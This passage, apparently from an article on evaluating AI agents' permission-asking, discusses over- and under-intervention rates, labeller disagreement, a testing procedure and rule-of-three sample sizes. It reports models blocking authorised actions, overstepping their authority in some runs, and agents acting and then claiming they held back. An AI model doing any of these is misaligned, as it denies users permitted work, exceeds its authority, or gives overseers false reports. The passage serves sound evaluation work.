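A single model, such as GPT-5.5, can make both kinds of error. With its reasoning turned off, it blocked 30.4% of authorised actions in SteerBench-Work and let through only 2% of unsafe ones. In AgentAbstain, it stopped properly in only about 60% of the altered versions of tasks it could do in their normal form. There is therefore no general answer to whether GPT-5.5 asks too much or too little, and a designer has to test it on the kinds of action it will take.

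### When people disagree about the right answer

Calculating either error rate requires knowing when the system should have asked. Pochampally used *Krippendorff's alpha* to measure how much the students agreed. Alpha is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The students' alpha was .543 for whether to act and .437 for which of the four responses to choose. Each pair of students agreed on whether to act in 74% to 80% of scenarios.

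A model's score can depend heavily on whose judgement the tester uses. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with one student in 52.7% of scenarios and with another in 77.9%. The models' ranking changed much less, so the labels are more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether a model is good enough.

In the pair about the 3 pm meeting, every model became less willing to move the meeting when the user had asked only for a review of the calendar, but most of the students would still have let the agent move it. By their labels, a model that stopped made an over-intervention error, even though moving the meeting would have exceeded the agent's authority by the standard of AuthorizationBench. Some users would be pleased to find the conflict resolved, but others would be annoyed that the agent had changed their calendar.

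The right answer can also vary for the same person. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners' decisions about permission depend partly on how familiar they are with the agent and where it is running. A developer might allow a command on a disposable test machine and refuse the same command on a live server. A scenario that leaves out such details may have no correct label.

If there is a written rule for when the system should ask, a tester can check the system against it. But the people who write the rule still have to agree on it, and it may not match what users want. Where users disagree, the designer could let each user set when the system asks, then test whether the system follows that setting.

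### A procedure for testing a system

These studies suggest the following procedure. It tests the system itself, while planted errors test the people who answer its questions.

1. *Write matched pairs.* Start with actions the system will really take, and change one feature at a time. For the assistant that cleans up a Downloads folder, one pair could differ only in whether the thumbnails go to the Trash or disappear permanently. Include dangerous-looking actions that somebody has already approved and harmless-looking ones that nobody requested. Have a second person look for accidental differences between the two versions.
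2. *Decide the right answers before running the test.* Use a written rule where one applies. Otherwise, ask several future users to label the cases independently. Keep cases that divide them out of the error rates and report them separately.
3. *Try several wordings.* Rephrase the instructions, and change the order of any options. If the results shift a lot, report the range instead of choosing the best result.
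4. *Let the system use real tools on a copy of the data.* Test the complete product, because the harness can change a model's behaviour. In AuthorizationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs with two harnesses and 18.9% with the third. Make both the right and the wrong action possible, and provide somebody, or a program, to answer questions properly.
5. *Check what happened to the data.* The agent's own report isn't enough. In 2.6% of the AgentAbstain runs where agents should have stopped, they acted and then claimed to have held back.
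6. *Report both error rates for each kind of action.* Compare them with the results of always asking, always acting and a simple keyword rule. A system that barely beats these may not be responding to the features that matter.
7. *Repeat the test after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools.*

### How many cases are enough

Serious under-intervention should be rare, so a small test may miss it. If a system fails each trial with probability p, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent trials without a failure. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

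Suppose the assistant asks before every permanent deletion in 300 trials. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/300, or 1%. An assistant that deletes files without asking in 1% of cases would pass this test about 5% of the time. By the same rule, confirming the 0.999 threshold for permanent deletion takes 3,000 error-free cases.

The limit is much weaker for any one kind of action. If only 30 of the 300 trials involved files without a backup, the failure rate for those files could be as high as about 10%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups of patients.

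In Pochampally's tests, no model took the forbidden action in any of the 268 trials where the user refused permission. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the combined failure rate is about 1.1%. But each of the five models had about 54 trials, so the limit for a single model is about 5.6%. Pochampally's slightly more cautious method gives limits of 1.4% and 6.6%.

Running the same cases again adds little evidence when a model answers consistently. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same answer all five times in 93.6% of the DelegationBench scenarios. For such a model, 300 trials made up of 60 scenarios run five times each provide little more evidence than 60 trials, for which the limit is 5%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns that standard confidence intervals are unreliable for small tests with related questions, and recommends methods better suited to such data.

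A clean result also depends on how well the tester looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises checking how thorough a study's methods were when it found no harm. A tester who reads only the assistant's final message could miss every file the assistant deleted without asking, even over 3,000 trials.

Over-intervention usually takes fewer cases to measure because it is more common. If the assistant asks needlessly in 50 of 200 cases, the estimate is 25%, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 32%. That is precise enough to show that the assistant asks too often, but 200 cases would provide little information about a rare and disastrous deletion.
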